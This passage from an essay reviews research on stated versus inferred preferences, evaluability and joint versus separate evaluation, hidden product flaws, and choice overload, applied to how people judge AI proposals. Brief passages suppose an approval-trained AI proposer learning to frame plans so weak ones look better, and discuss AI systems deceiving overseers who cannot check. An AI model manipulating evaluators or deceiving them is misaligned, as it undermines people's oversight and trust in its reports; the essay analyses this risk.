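The simpler alternative is to ask her how much each feature matters. She might divide 100 points between price, battery life, weight and screen, or rate the importance of each. Researchers call the results self-explicated weights. Giving these weights is a way of specifying what she wants, so comparisons between the two methods provide direct evidence on whether judging works better.

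*A Comparison of Conjoint Measurement with Self-Explicated Approaches* (Sattler and Hensel-Börner, 2007) reports that studies comparing the two methods' predictions frequently found no advantage for conjoint analysis over asking people directly. Conjoint analysis is popular partly because people expect it to predict better, since it asks participants to do something close to shopping. Sattler and Hensel-Börner cite an estimate of about 400 commercial applications a year in the early 1980s, and think the number probably passed 1,000 in the 1990s. Because asking people directly takes less time and money, they question whether companies should pay for conjoint analysis when it isn't clearly better.

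The inferred weights can be wrong. A laptop with a dozen attributes needs at least a dozen weights, and a person will answer only so many questions before she gets bored. Thirteen choices would be much less informative here than they were with lotteries, where two numbers were enough to describe most people fairly well. If she answers some questions carelessly, the software will also fit the weights partly to her mistakes.

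People may also change how they make choices as the survey goes on. Conjoint software usually treats all of a person's answers as if she had made every choice in the same way. Li, Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues (2022) argue that this assumption may fail when the questions are repetitive. Someone who starts by comparing the laptops in detail may end up looking only at the price. The inferred weights would then reflect both her shopping preferences and the shortcuts she took to finish the survey.

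Most conjoint studies also ask about imaginary purchases. Schramm (2025), in *Incentive alignment in conjoint analysis*, notes that this makes them vulnerable to hypothetical bias, where people answer differently because they won't have to pay for or live with what they pick. People who state their weights may be careless for the same reason, but hypothetical bias still removes part of the supposed advantage of choices.

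A weighted sum is also a poor description of many real decisions. Someone with three children may refuse to consider a car with fewer than five seats, however cheap it is. She can say so in one sentence, but the software has to infer it from a pattern of rejections. If the software only adds up weights, it will predict that a large enough discount would change her mind.

In *Unstructured Direct Elicitation of Decision Rules*, Ding, Hauser and colleagues (2011) let people write such sentences in a message that taught an agent which products to consider for them. The message could include strict requirements, trade-offs or both. The researchers first tried this with mobile phones, checking the rules against which of 32 phones people said they would consider, and then with cars, which have many more features. In the car study, participants had a chance to win $40,000 towards a car plus cash,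 which gave them good reason to explain themselves carefully. Their written instructions were better at predicting which cars they would consider than either weights inferred from products they had judged or an established questionnaire that asked for their rules in a fixed format.

Ellis and Huang found the opposite, though the tasks were very different. People can easily name what they refuse to have in a car, and these requirements decide which cars make the shortlist. Lotteries have few attributes to name, and it is hard to say how much extra risk a larger prize is worth. So instructions may be better for ruling options out, and choices may be better for fine trade-offs among those that remain, but neither experiment tested this directly.

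### Explaining a choice, and recognising one's own weights

Participants may have written poor prompts because they didn't know what drove their choices, or because they knew but didn't manage to write it down. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often don't know what drives their choices. In one of their experiments, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They tended to pick the pair on the far right, but said they chose it for its quality and denied that its position had mattered.

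Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, dispute this interpretation. The shoppers looked at the stockings from left to right. Suppose each shopper compared every pair with the one before and kept the newer pair if it seemed no worse. Since the pairs were identical, she would end up with the last one. She would be right that she had compared quality, even though the order affected her choice. To prove that she didn't understand her own choice, Nisbett and Wilson would have had to ask about the comparisons, but they didn't.

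More systematic tests work much like conjoint analysis. A psychologist asks people to judge many cases, infers the weight they gave each piece of information, and asks them to state those weights. Researchers call each set of weights a judgment policy, and the two sets often match poorly. Newell and Shanks cite a 1972 study of 13 professional stockbrokers who judged stocks from eight pieces of information. The correlation between stated and inferred weights was only 0.34, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relationship. Each of the eight items was the most important according to at least one broker.

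Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty suspected that people know more about their policies than they can put into numbers. In two studies, the later of which was *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (1992), they showed students a collection of policies and asked them to pick out their own. The students did much better than the usual comparison of weights would suggest, and the researchers called their insight "astonishing". So people may find it easier to recognise their own preferences than to state them. The baker from the earlier example might be unable to say how much she cares about colour and lettering in a logo, but recognise her priorities on a chart.

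In the same studies, however, when Reilly and Doherty predicted judgments they had held back from the analysis, the inferred weights did better than the stated ones in almost every case. Someone who recognises a policy could therefore not necessarily have supplied an equally good one. Some students also said they had found their stated policies by remembering particular numbers they had assigned, which takes memory rather than insight.

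In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (Harries and colleagues, 2000), that kind of memory was much less likely to help. British GPs decided whether to prescribe drugs, such as cholesterol-lowering ones, for 130 hypothetical patients, each described by 13 pieces of information. Ten months later, 32 of them looked at 12 bar charts of weights, one of which was their own, and picked the three that seemed closest to how they made decisions. If they had guessed, they would have included their own chart 25% of the time. They included it 48% of the time when the charts showed inferred weights and 50% when they showed stated weights.

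So the GPs recognised something, though it isn't clear what, and they missed their own policy about half the time. In a second study, Harries and colleagues recorded which information 30 GPs chose to look at while they decided. The pattern resembled how important the doctors said each item was, but not the weights implied by their decisions. The GPs may have known what they paid attention to, but not what affected their decisions. A doctor who always checks a patient's blood pressure could sincerely call it important, even if her prescriptions would have been nearly the same without it. If people who write prompts do this too, they will give an agent a list of what they look at and leave out how much each item counts.

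Newell and Shanks give several reasons why stated weights may look worse than they are. Researchers infer weights from a hundred or more judgments, but ask people to state their weights only once, at the end. People who are asked how important something is may also think the question is about medicine in general rather than their own decisions.

The made-up cases can also make stated and inferred weights differ. In real patients, high blood pressure and excess weight often go together, so a doctor can safely use either as a warning sign. To separate their effects, researchers invent patients who have only one. If the doctor keeps switching between the signs, the analysis will show that she relies moderately on each, whereas she will say that both matter a lot. Reilly and Doherty found a closer match between stated and inferred weights when the cases preserved the links found in real life.

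How researchers ask also matters. Newell and Shanks describe a study of 19 flight instructors in which structured interviews produced policies that predicted the judgments of 12 of the 19 better than inferred weights did. The sample is small, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people can't say what drives their judgments.

### Homes, films and nine attributes

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). People made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes or pairs of films. A table listed nine attributes of each option, such as a home's size, kitchen and nearby traffic, or a film's plot and dialogue. Afterwards, people reported how much each attribute had mattered, and the researchers compared these reports with weights inferred from the choices.

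The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 for films. Before publishing, the researchers described the homes task to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the result. Their average prediction was 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted a higher correlation.

The findings differ from those of older research partly because of the analysis. Earlier studies assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds them together. Morris and colleagues also allowed for shortcuts, such as basing the choice on a single attribute or giving equal weight to every attribute that matters. Only 40% of participants seemed to use the full weighted sum. If you fit a weighted sum to someone who used a shortcut, her accurate report of what she did can look wrong.

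The high correlations are less impressive because about half of the people in the homes studies relied on just one attribute, and it isn't hard to remember that you always picked the bigger home. But the correlations stayed high without these people, at 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films. The film average fell to 0.42 when the researchers looked only at each person's three most important attributes. People were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

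The researchers recruited observers to test whether people were just inferring their weights from their own choices. Each observer saw all 100 choices that one participant had made and tried to report that participant's weights, with a bonus for accuracy. The observers' correlations averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below those of the participants, who received no such bonus. People therefore seem to know something about their preferences that isn't obvious from their choices, at least to another person. This doesn't contradict the advantage Ellis and Huang found for choice data, because software is better than a human observer at extracting weights from a hundred choices.

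The two experiments also differed in how they asked people for their preferences. Morris and colleagues gave participants the nine attributes and a labelled scale for each, while Ellis and Huang gave them an empty box to write in. Someone filling an empty box has to know what she likes, decide what to mention, and find a way to express how strong each preference is. The results for homes and films suggest that asking people about specific attributes, as a questionnaire does, could improve many weak prompts. Someone else has to write the list of attributes, though, and the questionnaire would only be as good as that list. It may also suit a rented home better than, say, a chatbot's answers, for which researchers have also compared people's stated priorities with their ratings.

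Participants gave all of these reports after making their choices, when they had already seen 200 homes or films and practised trading one attribute against another. Morris and colleagues had also told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. A person who specifies what she wants before seeing any options has had no such practice, and the study doesn't show how accurate she would be. A high correlation also doesn't mean that choosing by the stated weights would lead to the right home. If two homes are nearly equal in value, a small error in one weight can reverse the choice. Most rented homes also don't come with a table of nine attributes.

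## Pricing two dictionaries: attributes that are hard to judge alone

Even a complete table of attributes helps only if the reader can tell which values are good. A tenant knows what a third bedroom is worth to her, but she may not know whether a home that uses 180 kilowatt-hours of energy per square metre a year is efficient unless she sees another that uses 90. Psychologists use the term evaluability for how easily people can judge an attribute on its own. Because attributes differ in evaluability, people can rank the same two options in opposite orders depending on whether they see them side by side (joint evaluation) or one at a time (separate evaluation).

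### Twice the entries and a torn cover

In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), Christopher Hsee asked 116 students to imagine they were studying music and planned to spend between $10 and $50 on a second-hand music dictionary. Dictionary A had 10,000 entries and was like new. Dictionary B had 20,000 entries and was like new except for a torn cover. Both came out in 1993.

One group saw both dictionaries and said how much they would pay for each. A second group saw only A and a third saw only B, and Hsee told them that the store had no other music dictionary. Read the Sequences, an online collection of essays about reasoning, gives the average prices:

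| | Dictionary A (10,000 entries, like new) | Dictionary B (20,000 entries, torn cover) |
|---|---|---|
| Seen alone | $24 | $20 |
| Seen side by side | $19 | $27 |

Suppose a student sees only B. She reads that it has 20,000 entries, but she doesn't know whether music dictionaries usually have 5,000 or 100,000, so the number hardly affects her price. She does know that a torn cover is worse than an intact one, so she lowers her offer. A student who sees only A can't judge its 10,000 entries either, but she likes its condition and offers more.

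A student who sees both dictionaries learns that B has twice as many entries as A. She still can't say whether 20,000 is a lot, but she knows it's better than 10,000, and most people who want a dictionary care more about its contents than its cover. She learns much less about the covers, because she already knew that a torn cover was bad.

When students saw the dictionaries side by side, their preference for B was statistically very clear. The evidence that students who saw only one dictionary valued A more was weaker, because a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten even if the two groups valued the books equally. But the change between the two ways of judging was far too large to attribute to chance, and Hsee found the same pattern in other choices.

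In one study, 112 students set a salary for a programmer who would use a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Students who saw both candidates offered $33,200 to the experienced one and $31,200 to the one with better grades. Students who saw only one candidate offered $26,800 if it was the experienced one and $32,700 if it was the one with better grades. They all knew what a good grade average was, but few knew whether 70 programs was a lot.

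### Turning the reversal off

If the reversal happens because the students don't know what counts as a good value, telling them should remove it. Hsee tested this with 202 students and two CD changers (players that hold several discs). One held 5 discs and had 0.003% total harmonic distortion, a measure of sound quality. The other held 20 discs and had 0.01% distortion. Every student learned that less distortion meant better sound. Half also learned that most CD changers had distortion between 0.002% and 0.012%.

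Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, report what the students were willing to pay:

| | 5 discs, 0.003% distortion | 20 discs, 0.01% distortion |
|---|---|---|
| No range given, seen alone | $212 | $256 |
| No range given, seen side by side | $228 | $204 |
| Range given, seen alone | $222 | $177 |
| Range given, seen side by side | $222 | $186 |

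Without the range, students who saw one machine based their offers on disc capacity, which they understood. When one added sentence gave the range, students who saw only the machine rated 0.01% could tell that this was near the bad end, and they offered $79 less than students who hadn't been given the range. The same machine then drew the higher offers whether students saw one or both.

This means that someone judging an AI system's proposals doesn't always need a second proposal to make sense of the first. She may only need to know what values are normal. It also rules out the simpler explanation that people just care more about sound quality when they compare, because the range didn't make sound quality any more important.

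### A dinner set with broken saucers

The dictionaries involved a real trade-off, so someone who prefers a tidy book to a comprehensive one hasn't made a mistake. Hsee (1998) removed the trade-off in *Less Is Better*, which asked 104 students what they would pay for dinnerware in a clearance sale. The smaller set had 24 intact pieces: eight dinner plates, eight bowls and eight dessert plates. The larger set had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken. A buyer who threw away the broken pieces would still have everything in the smaller set, plus six cups and a saucer.

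| | 24 pieces, all intact | 40 pieces, 31 intact |
|---|---|---|
| Seen alone | $32.69 | $23.25 |
| Seen side by side | $29.70 | $32.03 |

People who saw only one of the sets offered over $9 more if it was the smaller one. Few students know whether 31 usable pieces is a lot of dinnerware, so they compared that number with the only reference point they had, the total number of pieces in the box. The smaller set looked better because it was complete, while the larger one had damaged pieces.

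The smaller set is a dominated option, or very nearly one if you count the bother of throwing out the larger set's nine broken pieces. Hsee notes that nobody knowingly preferred it. Each student in the separate groups saw only one set, so only someone comparing the groups' answers could see the mistake. Someone who approves AI proposals one at a time might likewise give consistently higher ratings to worse proposals without ever making a choice that looked wrong to her.

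Hsee found the same effect with ice cream. People who saw one serving would pay $2.26 for 7 ounces that overflowed a small cup, but only $1.66 for 8 ounces that didn't fill a larger one. People who saw both would pay $1.56 for the 7 ounces and $1.85 for the 8. He suspected that people in the ice cream business wouldn't have shown the effect, because they know what 8 ounces is worth without looking at the cup.

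### How well the results hold up

Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) repeated Hsee's 1998 work in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations* and called the replication mostly successful. A conference abstract about the replication, *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), gives the effect sizes for 403 participants. An effect size is the difference between two averages divided by how much individual answers vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

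| | Worse option preferred when seen alone: original | Replication | Better option preferred side by side: original | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Dinnerware | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.09 |

In a third scenario, people thought a friend was more generous for giving a $45 scarf than a $55 coat. This scenario had no side-by-side version, and its effect grew from 0.70 to 0.99.

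The surprising half of the finding is solid. People who see only one option tend to value it more highly if it is the worse one. The expected half, that people who see both options value the better one more highly, is weaker. For dinnerware it almost vanished, as people who could see that one set contained everything in the other, and more, offered about the same for both. (The replication calculated its side-by-side figures slightly differently, so the comparison with the originals is rough.) The abstract suggests that Hsee's explanation may therefore be wrong.

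That seems a bit strong. Somebody who already owns cups may have no use for six more with one saucer between them, so she might reasonably offer the same price for both sets. The comparison would still have removed the $9 mistake. But the result does weaken the hope that people will pick the better option once they see both, since comparison may only stop them from preferring the worse one.

### Mode, knowledge and nature

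Hsee and Jiao Zhang later broadened the idea into *General Evaluability Theory*, in which three factors determine how sensitive people are to an attribute's value. The first is the evaluation mode, that is, whether they see options together or separately. The second is how much they know about the attribute, such as its usual range. The third is the attribute's nature, that is, whether people have an inborn sense of which values are good or have to learn it.

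Hsee and colleagues had already measured the effect of knowledge alone. They asked 294 students to rate a university applicant from 0 (extremely poor) to 10 (extremely good) based on an invented exam. Each student saw one score. Some knew only that higher was better, some also knew the average, and some knew the best and worst scores instead.

| What the student knew | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
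|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher is better | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average is 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The worst is 1,100 and the best 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Without a reference point, students rated the best possible applicant only 0.7 points higher than the worst possible one. Students who knew the average score could tell good scores from bad, but they rated 1,300 and 1,400 about the same. Only students who knew the range of scores made full use of them, and their ratings spread over more than five points.

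Knowledge here means knowing how a value compares with others, not just understanding the number. Hsee and colleagues give the example of a traveller who learns that a hotel room in a foreign country costs $50. She knows how much $50 is, but if she doesn't know what hotels there usually charge, she can't tell whether to be pleased.

Temperature is the standard example of an attribute people can judge by an inborn sense. Anyone who walks into a room at 5°C knows it is too cold, without comparing it to another room or knowing the average room temperature. Almost nobody is born able to judge the size of a diamond. To judge attributes like this, people need either knowledge or a comparison, and each can partly replace the other, as in the CD changer example.

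People have to learn how to judge most of the attributes that matter in an AI system's work, such as whether a proof is rigorous or a program is secure. But a reader can easily see whether a chatbot's answer is long and neatly formatted, and someone choosing a drone can react much more readily to its picture than to a performance figure. The theory predicts that non-expert judges will give these visible features too much weight, especially when they see one proposal at a time.

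### When comparing makes things worse

Showing people two options is not always the best approach. A person usually compares options only while choosing, then lives with just one. Hsee and Zhang (2004) argued in *Distinction Bias* that comparison therefore makes some differences look more important than they will feel.

In one scenario, people imagined selling copies of their own book. Those who considered several sales figures together expected to be noticeably happier with 160 copies sold than with 80, and happier again with 240. When separate groups each imagined one of these figures, their answers differed much less. Comparison didn't exaggerate the difference between selling no copies and selling some, because people know that selling none is disappointing without seeing another figure.

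Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021) repeated two of the 2004 experiments in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* and found the same result for the books. The replication database FORRT lists the overall outcome as mixed. Nobody actually sold any books, so the book scenario shows only that two ways of imagining happiness disagree. We have to assume that imagining one outcome is closer to living through it.

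Forecasts of what people do are better evidence because researchers can check them. A manager who sets a wage typically compares several possible wages, but each employee is hired at only one. Imas, Jung and Saccardo found that forecasters who saw several alternatives expected much larger changes in behaviour than those who saw only one, and that the forecasters who saw only one were more accurate.

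The CD changers may be an example of the same problem. Distortion of 0.01% is probably too low for most listeners to hear. If so, the students who knew the range and those who compared the machines paid extra for a difference they would not have noticed. The students who knew the least about distortion preferred the machine that held four times as many discs. That may have been the better choice, although they made it because they couldn't judge the distortion figures.

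The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018) that neither separate nor joint evaluation is reliable. In separate evaluation, people ignore what they can't assess, while in joint evaluation they may give too much weight to whatever differs between the options. A Marginal Revolution blog post about the paper, published under the same title (2018), applies this to the dictionaries. More entries may make a dictionary heavier and slower to use, and most of the time a reader looks up words that the smaller one also has. The torn cover could therefore matter more than the number of entries.

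Some reversals have no right answer. Hsee and colleagues describe an experiment by Max Bazerman and others in which people imagined settling a dispute with a neighbour. One settlement gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, and another gave each side $500. When people compared the settlements side by side, 75% found the unequal one more acceptable, but when people rated them one at a time, 71% gave the equal one the higher rating. Comparing may have made people notice the extra $100, or it may have distracted them from being treated unfairly. On Slovic's view that preferences are constructed, there may be no earlier preference for either method to measure.

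Sunstein argues that the best mode depends on the purpose. Ideally, people would judge each option with all the relevant alternatives in view, which he calls global evaluation, but he accepts that this often isn't feasible. Hsee had drawn a similar distinction in 1998, arguing that joint evaluation usually reflects an option's objective quality better, while separate evaluation may better predict how much someone will enjoy it. Hsee imagines a novelist who asks a critic to read two versions of a book and say which to publish. The critic compares them, but readers will see only the published one, so the critic could share their taste exactly and still recommend the wrong version.

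For AI proposals, this suggests asking whether the attribute matters only through somebody's experience. The tone of a chatbot's answer mostly does, so a small difference that people notice only when they compare two answers may not be worth much. The strength of a bridge matters even though drivers will never compare the bridge they are on with the rejected design, because a weak bridge could collapse.

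Whoever chooses the mode can also use it to influence the judgment. Hsee advised manufacturers and job applicants to seek a side-by-side comparison if they beat a rival on something hard to evaluate, and to avoid one if their advantage was easy to see. Sellers can also choose what to compare. The Marginal Revolution post gives the hypothetical example of an advertisement for a computer screen with 1.073 billion colour combinations, compared with a competitor's 16.7 million. An AI proposer trained to win approval could learn either tactic without anyone intending it to. It might present a plan alone because the plan's visible features are attractive, or beside an alternative that makes a trivial advantage look decisive.

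### Flaws that no buyer sees

The students who priced dictionaries could at least see the number of entries. For many products, an important attribute doesn't appear in the description, so comparing two descriptions won't reveal it. John Wentworth, who gave the example of the program that halts, thinks this is normal.

His best-known case, from *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* (2022), is a portable air conditioner. He searched Amazon for air conditioners, sorted by rating, and found a model with 4.7 stars out of 5. It blew hot air out of the window through a single hose. That air came from inside the room, so on a hot day an equal amount of warm outdoor air had to leak into the house to replace it. A second hose would solve the problem by drawing in outdoor air to carry the heat away.

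Only four of the 104 reviews gave the machine one star, and Wentworth found none that mentioned the incoming hot air. Buyers felt cool air in front of the machine and decided it worked. They also liked how easy it was to set up. Wentworth argues more generally that companies fix problems only when customers can notice them, and that waiting longer doesn't make a hidden problem obvious.

Seeing a two-hose model alongside might even have made the choice worse, because a shopper who had never heard of the leak would mainly notice that the two-hose model was harder to install.

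Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on robots and video games, disputed the example. The exhaust is usually much hotter than the air outside, so the machine still removes more heat than it lets in. His reasoning amounts to a simple formula for the share of the cooling that is lost:

$$\text{share lost} \approx \frac{T_{\text{outside}} - T_{\text{room}}}{T_{\text{exhaust}} - T_{\text{room}}}$$

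If the exhaust is at 130°F and you want a room at 70°F when it is 100°F outside, the loss is 30/60, or half. But few people use a small portable unit to cool a room by 30 degrees. With a more typical gap of 10 degrees, the formula gives about 20%, and Christiano put the real loss at 25–30% compared with a two-hose machine. He thought many buyers could sensibly accept that loss for the convenience. He also objected to trusting a clever argument over the reported experience of so many customers without investigating the conflict.

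The two sides then argued about the official US efficiency rating, which is supposed to account for the leak. A critic pointed out that the rating puts 80% of its weight on a test where the outside air is only 3°F warmer than the inside air, so the leak hardly counts. Christiano agreed that the test was too generous to single-hose machines, but didn't think the difference was large enough to change his estimate. A shopper who compared ratings would have relied on an assumption about outdoor temperature that she had almost certainly never heard of.

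Wentworth announced his air conditioner test in *Preregistration* before running it at home. In *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion*, he concluded that two hoses worked about twice as well as one, with large error bars. A spare hose cost about $20, so he thought informed buyers would pay for it. His test didn't show what they would do in a shop. One commenter noted that a leading review site's favourite two-hose machine cost about three times as much as the one Wentworth had found, and that the site's budget choice had one hose.

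Wentworth seems right that customers missed something important, since they couldn't have traded efficiency for convenience if they didn't know about the leak. The dispute also supports him indirectly, because two capable people still disagreed about one feature of one cheap appliance after hours of reading and a home experiment. But he chose the example because it was striking, so it doesn't show how common such flaws are.

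### The refrigerator nobody could build

Wentworth makes the wider claim in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). If he picked a random object in his house, such as his keyboard, carpet or refrigerator, and researched it thoroughly, he expects that he would usually find flaws he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. For example, a chair and desk can put your neck at a slightly awkward angle. You adjust without thinking, your neck hurts hours later, and you may never work out why. He expects people to be just as bad at judging alignment research done by AI systems, because they don't know what to look for.

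He admits that testing this would take a lot of work, since somebody would have to investigate many products in depth. In the comments, one reader who had once researched pens agreed with him, but another said that when he looks into popular products, he mostly discovers good design decisions that he hadn't appreciated.

Several people who share much of Christiano's view replied to that post, though he didn't. One wrote that Christiano claims only that judging is easier than generating, so a refrigerator's hidden faults don't matter unless building a better one would be easier than noticing them. Another commenter wrote that they can't make a water bottle or a pepper grinder, but can tell that the bottle doesn't leak and the grinder grinds. People who buy flawed goods are still far better off than if they had to make everything themselves.

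This is a convincing defence of shopping, where a pepper grinder that fails in an unforeseen way only ruins a meal. Wentworth answers that AI is different because one missed property might be enough for disaster. You can delegate every property you can check, but passing those checks doesn't make the system safe if its safety also depends on whether it is deceiving you and you can't check that.

His critics accept that some important properties are hard to check, but doubt that this makes delegation hopeless. If people can detect many forms of deception, they learn something about whether their training methods tend to produce deceptive systems, and could then stop or change the methods. One commenter also argued that the case for delegating doesn't depend much on how easy judging is. Suppose that AI systems become twice as capable as people, and somebody has to align the next generation.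 If the current systems are trustworthy, their help will improve the odds. If they aren't, more work by people alone probably won't rescue the situation. This argument assumes that the next generation will be built regardless, which someone who wants to slow AI development would dispute.

Hidden attributes hamper specifying as much as judging. A shopper who has never heard of the leak won't ask for two hoses in her instructions or look for them in a photograph. Wentworth similarly says he couldn't write down the conditions for the refrigerator that best serves his long-term values, because neither what he says he wants nor what he buys matches those values exactly. Still, specifying has one advantage once somebody has discovered a flaw, because every later shopper can copy "two hoses" into her instructions without understanding the physics.

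### Two plans for a box of letters

Suppose that an archivist has thousands of handwritten letters and wants historians to be able to search them by name. She asks an AI system how to transcribe them, and it could offer either of these plans:

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | 10 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Characters transcribed wrongly | 1% | 4% |

If it shows her only Plan B, she will probably approve, because she knows what two weeks means for her calendar and 4% sounds low. If it shows her only Plan A, ten weeks seems long, and 1% sounds about as low as 4% would. Like the students who saw only one dictionary, she has nothing to compare each plan with, so she is likely to rate the faster one higher.

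When she sees the plans side by side, she notices that Plan B makes four times as many mistakes, and she may well switch to Plan A. But the ratio would be the same if the error rates were 0.01% and 0.04%, when the difference wouldn't matter. She can learn from the comparison which plan is more accurate, but not whether the added accuracy is worth eight extra weeks.

For that, she needs to connect the percentages to what historians will do. Take a surname of seven letters, and assume that errors fall at random. The chance that the whole name is right is

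$$0.99^7 \approx 93\% \text{ under Plan A, and } 0.96^7 \approx 75\% \text{ under Plan B.}$$

If a letter mentions somebody once, a search will miss that letter about 7% of the time under Plan A and 25% of the time under Plan B. If the letter mentions her three times, the search fails only when all three are wrong, which happens about 0.03% of the time under Plan A and 1.5% under Plan B. So historians who study the family that wrote the letters would hardly notice the difference, and those who are looking for a servant mentioned once would notice it constantly. (Real errors cluster in letters with bad handwriting, so repeated mentions would help less than this.)

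The archivist could have worked this out from Plan B alone. She needed a reference point that fitted her purpose, and a second plan was a poor substitute for one. She could also have asked in her instructions for a plan that finds at least nine in ten of the people mentioned only once. But she would have had to know that single mentions were the difficult case, and she may not have thought about that until the 4% figure puzzled her.

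Neither the calculation nor the comparison would help if the transcription software tended to replace rare surnames with common ones. Changing "Smyth" to "Smith" adds only one wrong character, so the error rate would barely change, but nobody searching for "Smyth" would find the letter. Both plans might use the same software, and neither table has a row for this kind of error. She would discover the problem only by checking some of the transcribed names against the original letters.

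## Six jams or twenty-four: when more options put people off

The archivist had only two plans to compare. An AI system could almost as easily have offered her twenty, and the best of twenty will usually be better than the best of two. But many psychologists think a long list can make people put off the decision, regret it afterwards or enjoy the result less. This is called choice overload, and it conflicts with most economic models of choice, in which extra options can't make people worse off because they can ignore them.

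### Jams, chocolates and essays

Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published the best-known evidence in 2000. They set up a table of exotic jams at the entrance to an upscale grocery store, sometimes with six jams and sometimes with 24. Everyone who stopped received a coupon for $1 off any jam of that brand. The larger display attracted more people, but the smaller one led to far more purchases. Of the 104 shoppers who stopped when there were six jams, 31 (30%) used the coupon. Of the 145 who stopped when there were 24, only four (3%) did.

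The coupon covered the brand's whole range, so shoppers who saw six jams could still buy any of the others. The small display worked like a shortlist, like six options an AI system picks out of the thousands it could have produced.

In another experiment, 67 people chose from either six or 30 chocolates. Those who had 30 enjoyed choosing more, but found it harder and more frustrating. They rated the chocolate they picked 5.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 among those who had six. Only 12% of them accepted a box of chocolates instead of money for taking part, compared with 48% of those who chose from six.

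Iyengar and Lepper also found that people wrote worse essays when they had more topics to choose from. Of the three experiments, this one comes closest to measuring decision quality, but it doesn't show that people chose worse topics. They may have chosen equally good ones and then put less effort into the writing.

### An average effect close to zero

Other researchers had trouble repeating these results. Benjamin Scheibehenne ran the jam experiment in an upscale German supermarket with 504 people, about twice as many as in the original, and found no overload. Rainer Greifeneder found none with chocolates. The two then joined Peter Todd to collect every relevant experiment they could find, including unpublished ones.

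*Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 experiments with a total of 5,036 participants. These gave 63 comparisons between a smaller set of options, averaging seven, and a larger set, averaging 34. People chose among jelly beans, wines, mobile phones, mutual funds and dating partners. The average effect size was 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12), where a positive number means overload and 0.2 would count as small. The effect size was 0.77 in the jam study and 0.88 in the chocolate study.

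The individual results varied much more than chance would explain. The researchers' estimate of this variation implies that in most settings the true effect could lie anywhere from about −0.7 (a sizeable benefit from more options) to 0.7 (a sizeable harm). When the researchers dropped the six highest and six lowest results, most of the unexplained variation disappeared, and the average stayed at zero.

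Published articles reported more overload than unpublished manuscripts, and early studies reported more than later ones. You would expect this pattern if journals preferred a surprising finding to the less surprising results that followed it. The effect didn't depend on how many options the larger set contained, whether people made real or imaginary choices, or whether they lived in the United States.

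### Four factors that make overload more likely

In *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) combined 99 observations from 7,202 people and found more support for choice overload. They identified four factors that influence whether a larger set causes overload, and found a significant overall effect after accounting for them.

One factor is the complexity of the option set, which depends on how the options compare. If one laptop is cheaper, faster and lighter than the rest, a shopper can choose easily whether there are six or 60. If each laptop has something the others lack, such as a touchscreen or a longer warranty, every extra laptop gives her more trade-offs to think about.

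More options are also more likely to put people off when choosing is difficult, such as when people have a time limit, must justify their choice to somebody, or must read a lot of information about each option. In one experiment, people chose pencils from a set of six or 30. The larger set made them less satisfied when the descriptions covered six attributes, but not when they covered only one.

Preference uncertainty means not knowing what you like before you look. Someone who always drinks dark-roast Colombian coffee can look for it on a menu of 50 coffees and ignore the rest, but a newcomer has to work out how the coffees differ and which differences matter to her.

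The last factor is the person's goal. Someone browsing kitchen designs for pleasure may happily look at 200, but the same 200 may feel like a chore if they have to order a kitchen by Friday. Chernev and colleagues found more overload when people mainly wanted to minimise effort. That is worrying for AI proposals, because people often delegate to an AI system to save effort.

Scheibehenne and colleagues calculated effect sizes for several experiments that varied one of these conditions. Positive numbers again mean that the larger set did harm:

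| Options | Condition with less overload | Condition with more overload |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolates, 6 or 30 | No time pressure: 0.08 | Time pressure: 1.21 |
| Pencils, 6 or 30 | One attribute: −0.12 | Six attributes: 0.81 |
| MP3 players, 6 or 30 | Four attributes: −0.28 | Nine attributes: 0.54 |
| Chocolates, 4 or 16 | Ideal chocolate in mind: −0.36 | No ideal in mind: 0.72 |
| Coffees, 5 or 50 | Familiar with coffee: 0.09 | Less familiar: 0.64 |
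| Jelly beans, 10 or 50 | Decided whether to buy, then chose: −0.67 | Chose, then decided whether to buy: 0.22 |

The differences are large and mostly in the expected direction. But each of these comparisons involved fewer than 90 people, and each version of the time-pressure experiment had only 21, so the exact numbers aren't very reliable.

Leilei Gao and Itamar Simonson, who ran the jelly bean experiment, explained the result by arguing that people who first decide whether to buy anything look at the selection as a whole, and a big selection is attractive. People who first pick an option compare it with the others. In a big selection the best few are often nearly identical, so no single one stands out as worth buying.

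### What an average can show

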